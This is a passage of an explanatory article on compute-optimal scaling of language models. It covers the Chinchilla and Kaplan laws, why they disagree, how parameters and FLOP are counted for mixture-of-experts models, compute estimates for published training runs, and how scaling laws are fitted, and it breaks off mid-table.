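# How Architecture and Data Change the Balance of Model Size, Training Tokens and Compute

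## Parameters, tokens and compute: the balance in an ordinary model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In a training run, developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers step by step to improve its predictions. Compute-optimal scaling is the study of how to get the best model out of a fixed amount of computation. A developer can use that computation for a larger model, more text, or more work on each piece of text, and using more for one leaves less for the others. A laboratory usually knows how many chips it will have and for how long, and it can seldom afford to train its largest model twice, so it chooses the split beforehand from experiments on much smaller models.

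### The quantities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In the web text used for the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a word averaged about 1.4 tokens, and 20.3 million documents yielded some 23 billion tokens. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that multiply and combine the numbers representing the text. N is the number of parameters. An ordinary model, called dense, uses practically all of its parameters on every token.

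In each training step, the model reads a batch of tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if that probability were always one. A backward pass then computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and an update rule called the optimizer moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

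Researchers count the work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model the total, C, is approximately

C = 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) that training performs per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or about 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about 4 more, because it computes one set of derivatives for the weights and another for the numbers that flow between layers. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, such as the work that grows with the length of the input. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would need about ten years for that.

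### A law for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI laboratory DeepMind and described their final losses with one formula:

L = L_inf + A/N^α + B/D^β

L_inf is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, because no one can predict exactly how a person will continue a sentence. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α, β and L_inf to measured losses. The exponents α and β set how fast the two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

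The most useful constants for examples come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which tried to replicate the DeepMind fit using 240 data points recovered from a figure in the DeepMind paper. Its constants did not match the published ones, and the DeepMind team later confirmed that its own fitting routine had stopped too early. The new values are L_inf = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the loss due to size, and doubling the tokens removes about 22% of the loss due to training. Each further doubling removes the same percentage of what is left, and the total loss cannot fall below L_inf.

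### The best split

With C fixed, choosing N also fixes D, because D = C/(6N). Putting that into the law leaves a formula in N alone:

L(N) = L_inf + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The lowest loss lies where the slope is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N, and remembering that (6N/C)^β is the same thing as 1/D^β, gives the condition for a compute-optimal model, one with the lowest predicted loss among all models with the same C:

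αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For a slight increase in model size, the left side of the condition is the gain per percent from the larger model, and the right side is the loss per percent from the tokens given up to keep compute fixed. The model is too small if the left side is bigger, and too large for its data if the right side is bigger.

Substituting D = C/(6N) once more and solving for N, then for D:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

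D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to one, as they must if N times D is to equal C/6. It may look odd that β, the exponent for tokens, sits on top in the formula for parameters. But a large β means that the loss due to limited training shrinks quickly, so a modest number of extra tokens is enough and more of any new compute can go to size.

Dividing D by N gives the number of tokens per parameter:

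D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

This ratio is constant only if α equals β. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponent is about −0.025, so the best ratio falls by about 6% for every tenfold increase in compute. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, it rises by about 22%. Over a thousandfold increase, the first fit gives a fall of 16% and the second a rise of 82%, although both are based on much the same experiments. Forecasts that extend either fit far beyond the data are therefore uncertain.

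### An example at 10^24 FLOP

Take a budget of 10^24 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb, which Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recovered under three different ways of counting the parameters in the DeepMind experiments. Then D = 20N, and

10^24 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so N is the square root of 8.33 × 10^21, or about 91 billion parameters, and D is about 1.83 trillion tokens. Solving the full formulas with the refitted constants gives nearly the same answer: 96 billion parameters and 1.74 trillion tokens, a ratio of 18.

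The same constants show what a worse split would cost. All four of these runs use 10^24 FLOP:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss due to size | Loss due to limited training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 billion | 3.65 trillion | 80 | 0.0946 | 0.0529 | 1.9647 |
| 91 billion | 1.83 trillion | 20 | 0.0743 | 0.0682 | 1.9597 |
| 183 billion | 0.91 trillion | 5 | 0.0584 | 0.0879 | 1.9635 |
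| 365 billion | 0.46 trillion | 1.25 | 0.0459 | 0.1133 | 1.9764 |

Near the optimum, the differences in total loss are tiny, and a model twice or half the best size has a loss less than 0.005 higher. But small differences in loss correspond to larger differences in compute, because along the line of best splits the loss above L_inf shrinks only as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which here is C^(−0.178). A balanced run would therefore match the loss of the 365-billion-parameter model with a little over half the compute, and that of the model twice the best size with about 14% less compute.

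### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The last row of the table is roughly how laboratories built their largest models between 2020 and 2022, because of a study by Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27. By that rule, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data." Extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP, far beyond the range of their experiments, their fitted constants give a model on the order of a trillion parameters and only 200 to 250 billion tokens.

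GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, had about one. MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, had about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that, as compute increases, model size and training tokens should grow at about equal rates. They estimated the exponents in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss that any of their models reached at each level of compute, which gave N growing as C^0.50. Second, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the minimum of each curve of loss against size (an isoFLOP curve), which gave C^0.49. Third, they fitted the formula for L directly, which gave C^0.46. By any of these estimates, with ten times the compute, both the model and the number of training tokens should be roughly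 three times larger.

They then tested the claim at full scale. They estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. On BIG-bench, a set of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla is also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it takes much less compute to run.

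This was a strong result, but it did not test the split alone. The team also changed the optimizer and slightly altered the data mix, and when a model is trained on four times as much text, that text is more likely to include some of the test questions. They had only two comparable runs at that scale, with none in between. Still, these differences cannot easily explain a gap of seven to ten points, and the field changed its approach. The ratio of 20 from this work minimizes loss for a given training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that it is optimal only in this sense. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may choose to train a smaller one for longer.

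### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is the size of the optimizer's steps, and developers usually reduce it toward the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule planned for about 130 billion tokens in every run. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point, so runs on fewer tokens looked less effective than they were. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a version of the same explanation, attributing the error to extrapolation from early training.

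Two groups tested the schedule in 2024, and neither found that it mattered much. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding, a table that turns each token of the vocabulary into a row of numbers, out of both N and C. Kaplan and colleagues did this because the trends for models of different depths then lined up better. The embedding grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows with roughly the cube of the width. Leaving it out therefore hardly matters for a large model, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters, the embedding makes up half of the total.

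To test how much of the gap this could explain, Pearce and Song used the DeepMind law to simulate 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, then left the embedding out of the parameter count. The exponent for N was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

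Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, went at it with real runs, over 900 of them, on models from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then repaired it one piece at a time. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, the results were these:

| Set-up | N grows as C to the power | Best tokens per parameter, across the budgets tested |
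|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune optimizer settings for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues also left out the compute used by the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. That layer accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Their warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, so small models had to train on too many tokens just to complete it. Their batches were also so large that a small model with the best balance of size and training tokens would train for only a few hundred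 steps.

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run changed the exponent by 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this correction essential, but the final set-up reached their result without any decay.

The two groups agree that the problem came from errors in the best sizes found for small models, which shrank with scale and so changed the slope of the fitted line. They disagree about how much of the problem came from the way parameters and compute were counted. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the embedding, whereas in Porian's sequence of corrections the final layer accounts for 0.13 of a total change of 0.34 in the exponent. Part of this disagreement comes from different starting points. Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song started from 0.73, the value Kaplan and colleagues reached after adjusting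 for their oversized batches.

More recent work favors tuning as the explanation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and found a reasonable law under each of six ways of counting parameters. The quality of the law depended on how many optimizer settings were tried at each model size. Trying 4 settings revealed no law, 64 gave a rough one, and 256 gave an accurate one. The best split between model size and tokens may still differ between counts, so whether embedding parameters are included could still matter. But the results suggest that any scaling law from small, lightly tuned models deserves suspicion, whether it is Kaplan's or a newer one.

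### Mixture-of-experts models

So far, N has stood for both how much the model can hold, in A/N^α, and how much compute each token takes, in 6ND. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) notes that parameter count is a fair stand-in for compute per token in ordinary transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, because the two rise together. In mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, parameter count can grow without a matching rise in compute per token.

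A transformer is a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token's representation take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In some or all layers, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) already described experiments with up to thousands of experts in a layer, only a handful of which ran on each example.

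Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out the steps in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. After attention, a token reaches the layer as a list of numbers. The router, a single learned matrix, multiplies this list to produce one score for each expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores, and a softmax function converts them into shares, which are positive and add up to one. The k chosen experts process the token, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its share. The router is trained along with the experts, usually with a penalty that pushes it to spread tokens evenly among them. With 128 experts and 8 chosen for each token, an expert processes one token in sixteen on average.

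Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters, N_tot, are all the weights it stores; its active parameters, N_act, are those it uses on any one token. Yoon and colleagues list both for several open models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of Chinese models, gives them for much larger ones:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
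| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 1.3 billion | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts (6%) for each token, but 11% of its weights are active because every token also uses attention and the other shared parts. Its sparsity, the share of the model left idle on each token, is therefore 94% counted by experts, as in Abnar and colleagues' formula, or 89% counted by parameters.

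Compute depends on the active parameters, so C = 6 × N_act × D. In the earlier example, 10^24 FLOP trains a model with 91 billion parameters on 1.83 trillion tokens. If the developer turns it into an MoE that still uses 91 billion parameters on each token but stores 910 billion, the FLOP count stays the same, but the run now has 20 tokens per active parameter and 2 per total parameter. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that the standard laws prescribe a ratio of tokens to parameters without specifying which parameters to count.

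The law does not work for the MoE with either parameter count in the size term. With N_act in both the size term and the budget, it predicts no benefit from the 819 billion parameters that sit idle at any moment, yet such models do reach lower losses than dense ones with the same active size when the training text is fresh. With N_tot in the size term and N_act in the budget, extra experts lower the predicted loss without adding compute. Adding another expert is then always better, so the calculation that gave a best N for the dense model has no answer. Abnar and colleagues call these weights "FLOP-free parameters", but they are free only in the count of operations. A weight used on one token in sixteen may be worth less than one used on every token, and experiments have to determine how much it is worth.

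A developer planning a run starts with a compute budget, an architecture and a mix of training data, and looks for the model size and number of tokens with the lowest predicted loss. For a dense model on a familiar mix of text, the formulas for N and D are nearly enough to choose both. An outsider forecasting the size of another laboratory's next model must first estimate the budget, the architecture and the data.

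## Counting the compute that each token costs

To estimate a training run's compute, an outsider needs the number of tokens and the compute per token. The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter accounts for most of the compute per token in a large model, but it can leave out a third of it in a small mixture-of-experts model.

### From the architecture to the FLOP count

The full count has four steps: find the active parameters, multiply their number by 6, add the part of the attention cost that grows with context length, and multiply the result by the number of tokens. Context length is the number of tokens in one training sequence. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens in the sequence, then adds up those tokens' values, giving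 more weight to the ones whose keys match best. This work grows with context length because a longer sequence has more earlier tokens to compare and add. Parameters produce the lists, but the comparing and adding use no parameters, so the shortcut leaves out that work.

Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 MoE models and used an explicit formula for M, the compute per token:

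M = 6 × N_act + 6 × T × H × W × layers

T is the context length, H is the number of query heads in each layer, and W is the number of entries in one head's query vector. Total compute is C = M × D.

The paper describes M as the FLOP of the forward pass, but both 6s also include the backward pass. For the weights, the 6 is 2 FLOP forward and 4 backward. For attention, comparing one query with one key takes W multiplications and about W additions, and adding in one weighted value takes the same again, which makes 4W FLOP for each earlier token. A token has T/2 earlier tokens on average, so each head uses 2TW FLOP per token in the forward pass. The backward pass takes twice as much, which brings the total to 6TW. Wan and colleagues also set total training compute equal to M × D, which holds only if M covers both passes. Multiplying M by three to add the backward pass would therefore give three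 times the true compute. The formula in the main text also has a stray factor for the number of layers in its first term, but the appendix has the correct version, shown above.

The share of compute that 6 × N_act misses depends on the shape of the model. In the first 216 configurations that Wan and colleagues sampled, all with sequences of 8,192 tokens, M ranged from 7 to 17 FLOP per active parameter. The shortcut would have counted 86% of the compute at M = 7 and 35% at M = 17. The value of M that gave the lowest loss fell as the budget grew. Larger models are usually wider, representing each token with a longer list of numbers. The parameters in a layer grow roughly with the square of the width, while the attention cost grows in proportion to the width, so the shortcut becomes more accurate as models get larger.

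### A worked count

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models in enough detail to check the whole procedure. The largest, 375B-A23B, is an MoE with 61 layers and a width of 6,144. Each layer has 48 query heads and 8 heads for keys and values, all with 128 entries. The first three layers each have an ordinary feed-forward network. The other 58 each have 192 experts, of which a token uses 8, plus one shared expert that every token uses. Each network or expert has three matrices.

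| Part of the model | Parameters used per layer | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 61 layers | 2 × 6,144 × 128 × (48 + 8) | 5.37 billion |
| Ordinary networks, 3 layers | 3 × 6,144 × 16,384 | 0.91 billion |
| Experts, 58 layers | 9 × 3 × 6,144 × 1,792 | 17.24 billion |
| Sum | | 23.52 billion |

The K2 Team reports 23.59 billion, and the difference comes from the routers, which have 68 million parameters in all. Counting all 193 experts in each layer instead of the 9 in use gives 376 billion, which also matches the published count.

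Multiplying 23.59 billion by 6 gives 141.5 billion FLOP per token. The team pre-trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the attention term is 6 × 8,192 × 48 × 128 × 61, or 18.4 billion. One more piece is missing, because both these parameter counts and the formula of Wan and colleagues leave out the embedding and the final layer. The embedding is a table lookup and costs almost nothing. With a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, the final layer takes 6 × 6,144 × 250,624, or another 9.2 billion FLOP. The same arithmetic for two smaller models in the family gives these costs, in billions of FLOP per token:

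| Model | 6 × N_act | Attention term | Final layer | Total | Share the shortcut misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B (dense) | 193.3 | 25.8 | 7.7 | 226.7 | 15% |
| 36B-A4B (MoE) | 28.0 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 41.5 | 33% |
| 375B-A23B (MoE) | 141.5 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 169.2 | 16% |

The K2 Team trained the dense 32B model and the MoE 36B-A4B model on the same 22 trillion tokens. The MoE model has about one-seventh as many active parameters but uses between one-sixth and one-fifth as much compute per token. The reduction in compute is smaller because attention and the final layer take up a larger share of the compute in a narrow model with few active parameters.

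Multiplying by the 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training gives 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest model, against 2.14 × 10^24 from the shortcut.

The gap widens with longer sequences. After pre-training, the team trained the same model on another 1.9 trillion tokens while raising the context length from 8,192 tokens to about 32,000, then 131,000, then 524,000. At the longest setting, the attention term is 64 times as large as in pre-training, and the compute per token is about eight times as high. By the formula, this stage took 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 35% of the compute of pre-training for 13% as many tokens. Training at the longest setting alone took about 17% of the compute of pre-training for 2% as many tokens. The true figures may be lower, because developers often pack several short documents into one long sequence and stop each from attending to the others.

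Some newer designs limit this growth, so the formula overestimates their compute. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom, describes a model in which each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. SK Telecom introduced this limit only after training the model with full attention up to that length, so a careful count has to treat the stages separately.

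### Epoch AI's two methods

Outsiders seldom have such a complete description of a model. When a developer has not published the compute, Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a database of notable AI models, estimates it either by counting operations or from the hardware, as *Estimation* explains.

Counting operations follows a simpler version of the procedure above and also multiplies by the number of passes over the data. For an MoE, Epoch AI counts only the active experts. Its worked example is the original transformer of 2017, a translation model with 213 million parameters. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP for a forward pass on one token, and including the backward pass triples this. Training used batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, so the total is about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut of multiplying all 213 million parameters by 6 and by the number of training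 tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. This is an overcount because almost 30% of the parameters are in embedding tables, where each token only requires looking up a row.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and its utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. For the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures, the developer reported about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30%, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because developers rarely publish their utilization. It considers 30 to 50% typical for large runs. When neither method is possible, it estimates compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

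*A.X K2 Technical Report* gives enough information to use both methods. The model has 33 billion active parameters, and SK Telecom pre-trained it on about 8.2 trillion tokens, so the shortcut gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company planned the run for 512 NVIDIA B200 chips and about 70 days, or 3.1 × 10^9 chip-seconds. A B200 has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 to 50% utilization, the hardware method gives 2.1 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1.3 to 2.1 times the shortcut's estimate.

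Part of that gap comes from the shortcut, which leaves out the attention term and perhaps the final layer. The 70 days were also a plan, and the actual run may have been longer or shorter. Utilization may also have been lower. The two methods agree if the chips ran at 23% of their peak, which is not unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a chip with slower memory and connections than the otherwise similar H100.

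The arithmetic format can produce a similar error. The H800 has a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit, so an analyst who guesses the wrong format is off by a factor of about 1.5 before accounting for utilization. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers did not report the format or whether they used their chip's faster circuits, which leaves the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

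The methods also measure slightly different things, because chip time includes work that the developer later threw away. During pre-training of the 375B-A23B model, the K2 Team went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times after a jump in the loss or another problem, and repeated the steps in between. At one point the run restarted from the same copy more than forty times before it got past a problem. The 15.1 trillion tokens don't include any of the discarded steps. An operation count based on the final tokens therefore gives the compute behind the finished model, while a hardware estimate is closer to what the developer used.

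Epoch AI attaches a 90% confidence interval to each entry in its database. An entry marked "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. An entry that lacks only a utilization figure is usually still "confident". GPT-4's entry is "speculative" because the estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

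### Published runs

Unlike the full formula, the shortcut needs only figures that many developers publish, which helps when comparing runs across developers. The table below uses the shortcut for all runs, so its compute figures are lower bounds, and its token counts cover only pre-training.

The dense model is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The MoE models with a published token count come from four developers: the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, SK Telecom, and the K2 Team. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports 32 and 33 trillion for that model's two successors. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figures for an earlier Moonshot AI flagship. SK Telecom's model is A.X K2. The K2 Team's parameter counts leave out the embedding and final layer.

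| Run | N_tot (billions) | N_act (billions) | D (trillions) | 6 × N_act × D (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 39 | 39 |
| K2-Horizon 32B (dense) | 32.2 | 32.2 | 21.9 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 680 | 680 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 484 | 16 |
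| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | 8.2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 248 | 12 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 376 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 640 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 673 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2,460 | 113 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 36.2 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 4,700 | 606 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | not stated | – | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 | 49 to 52 | not stated | – | – | – |

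The five largest MoE runs with a known token count used 248 to 673 training tokens per active parameter, but only 12 to 40 per total parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, used 39 tokens per parameter, which is within the range for total parameters. The two smaller MoE models used far more tokens per parameter by either measure. The small dense model used 680, just above the range for active parameters and far above the range for total parameters.

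The last two rows are the newest and least complete. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the company's largest open model, gives 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. Training would therefore have taken at least 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, but the total can't be calculated without the number of tokens. The French company Mistral built Large 4 with 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips. Gerke, in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, puts its active parameters at around 49 billion, whereas Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives 52 billion for the version released later. Neither article gives the number of training tokens or the length of the run, so using either of Epoch AI's methods would require guessing.

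### Common errors

Using total parameters for an MoE produces by far the largest error. For Kimi K2, it gives 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31 times the right figure. The model would appear to have taken more than twice the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, when it took about a thirteenth as much.

A second error is to leave out reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful behavior more likely. The compute is hard to count because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes the usual 6, so an attempt used once takes around 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Each token in a discarded attempt adds another 2 FLOP per active parameter. The chips are also used less fully.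 Denain and Wu assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, although their article gives 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix.

Developers have started to use much more compute after pre-training. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), based on a company statement, describes K3.1 Pro as an upgrade of K3 that took significantly more compute after pre-training. A count based on pre-training tokens would give both models the same compute. Lautier reports that Mistral followed the preview of Large 4 with three weeks of reinforcement learning, and that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The largest K2-Horizon model trained for 13.3 days after its long-context stage. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 of those days, and the team trained separate versions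 for five kinds of task. The model spent the rest learning from about 330 billion tokens of examples, 2% as many as in pre-training.

Analysts also have to check which stages a published figure covers. Denain and Wu include everything after pre-training in the compute of a final training run. Epoch AI's database puts fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in a separate column.

The last common error is to directly compare token counts from different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), another recent model's technical report, gives a pre-training total of about 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers the developers tested, because Motif 3's tokenizer can join several words into one token. A smaller vocabulary raises the count. The K2 Team gave its smallest model a vocabulary of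 64,256 tokens, about a quarter the size of the others', and had to lengthen its training sequences from 32,000 tokens to 40,000 to fit the same documents.

The developer's own token count is the right one for computing FLOP, since the model does its computation once per token. To compare how much text two models were trained on, an analyst should convert both counts to a common unit. One way is to run the same sample of text through both tokenizers and compare the average number of bytes per token. Otherwise, two models of equal size trained on the same text could differ by 20% in tokens per parameter.

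## Fitting a scaling law and judging how firm its optimum is

Published scaling-law constants were fitted to other models and data, so a laboratory planning a large run usually refits the law on its own small models. It can place more trust in the resulting split between model size and training tokens if the small runs determine the constants precisely and if a wrong split would only slightly worsen the model's performance.

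### From training runs to an optimum

Researchers first choose several compute budgets, usually spaced by equal factors. At each budget C, they train models of many sizes N, each on D = C/(6N) tokens. Plotting final loss against the logarithm of N gives a shallow U-shaped curve for each budget. Loss rises on the left because the models are too small, and on the right because they had too few tokens.

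There are two ways to get from these curves to a law. One is to fit the minima. Researchers draw a parabola through each U,

L = p(log N)² + q log N + r

and take its lowest point, log N = −q/(2p), as the best size at that budget. They then plot the best sizes against compute on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line, whose slope is the exponent of C in the formula for N. The other way is to fit the whole surface, by searching for the values of L_inf, A, α, B and β that come closest to all the measured losses at once.

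Every run on a curve uses the same compute, so the largest budget accounts for almost all of the total. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, simulated experiments with five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and 15 model sizes at each. Training those 75 models would take about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, 90% of it at the largest budget. That is under 2% of the compute for a 10^24 FLOP run, but the fit would have to be extrapolated across a thousandfold gap in compute. Adding a sixth budget at 10^22 FLOP would cut the gap to a hundredfold, but would take additional compute equal to 15% of the final run.

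DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek have all fitted the minima, which takes only simple curves. The method gives a best split but doesn't predict the loss, and it is biased because the U is close to a parabola only near its lowest point. Further out, one side rises faster than the other unless α equals β. In noise-free simulations with DeepMind's published constants, Czech and colleagues found that a grid from 1/16 to 16 times the best size made the recommended number of tokens 5% too low. For a law with α three times β, the error was 23%. A grid from half to twice the best size reduced the errors to 0.3% and 1.7%, but a narrow grid works only if researchers already know roughly what the best size is. If their guess drifts away from the best size as compute grows, the fitted exponent is also wrong, and the error grows with extrapolation.

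Meta fitted the minima for Llama 3. Czech and colleagues recovered the individual results from a figure in Meta's paper and fitted them using both the minima and the surface. At the compute of the 405-billion-parameter model, fitting the minima gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than fitting the surface. The two methods nearly agreed after the team removed the compute budgets with off-center grids or barely curved U-shaped curves.

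Fitting the surface avoids the parabola but makes the search harder. The usual method starts from a grid of initial guesses (4,500 of them in DeepMind's version), improves each one step by step and keeps the best result. The search can stop before it reaches the best fit, as DeepMind's did, because the fit is much more sensitive to the exponents than to A and B. Czech and colleagues recommend searching over only the two exponents, since for any trial values of α and β, ordinary linear regression gives the best L_inf, A and B exactly. On noise-free data this recovered all five constants almost perfectly. Real losses are noisy, however, and a better search cannot make up for information missing from the runs.

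### How far errors in the parameter count move the optimum

Schaeffer and colleagues tested one source of error in the DeepMind fit, the number of parameters in each model. They kept the measured losses, changed the parameter counts and refitted the law. Three plausible counts had all given about 20 tokens per parameter, although they differ by up to 15.2%. With each of them, the best ratio fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for every tenfold increase in compute.

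They then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways:

| Change to the parameter counts | Effect on the constants | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by one number, from 0.001 to 1,000 | A changes, α hardly at all | Moves by roughly the inverse of that number, but stays constant as compute grows |
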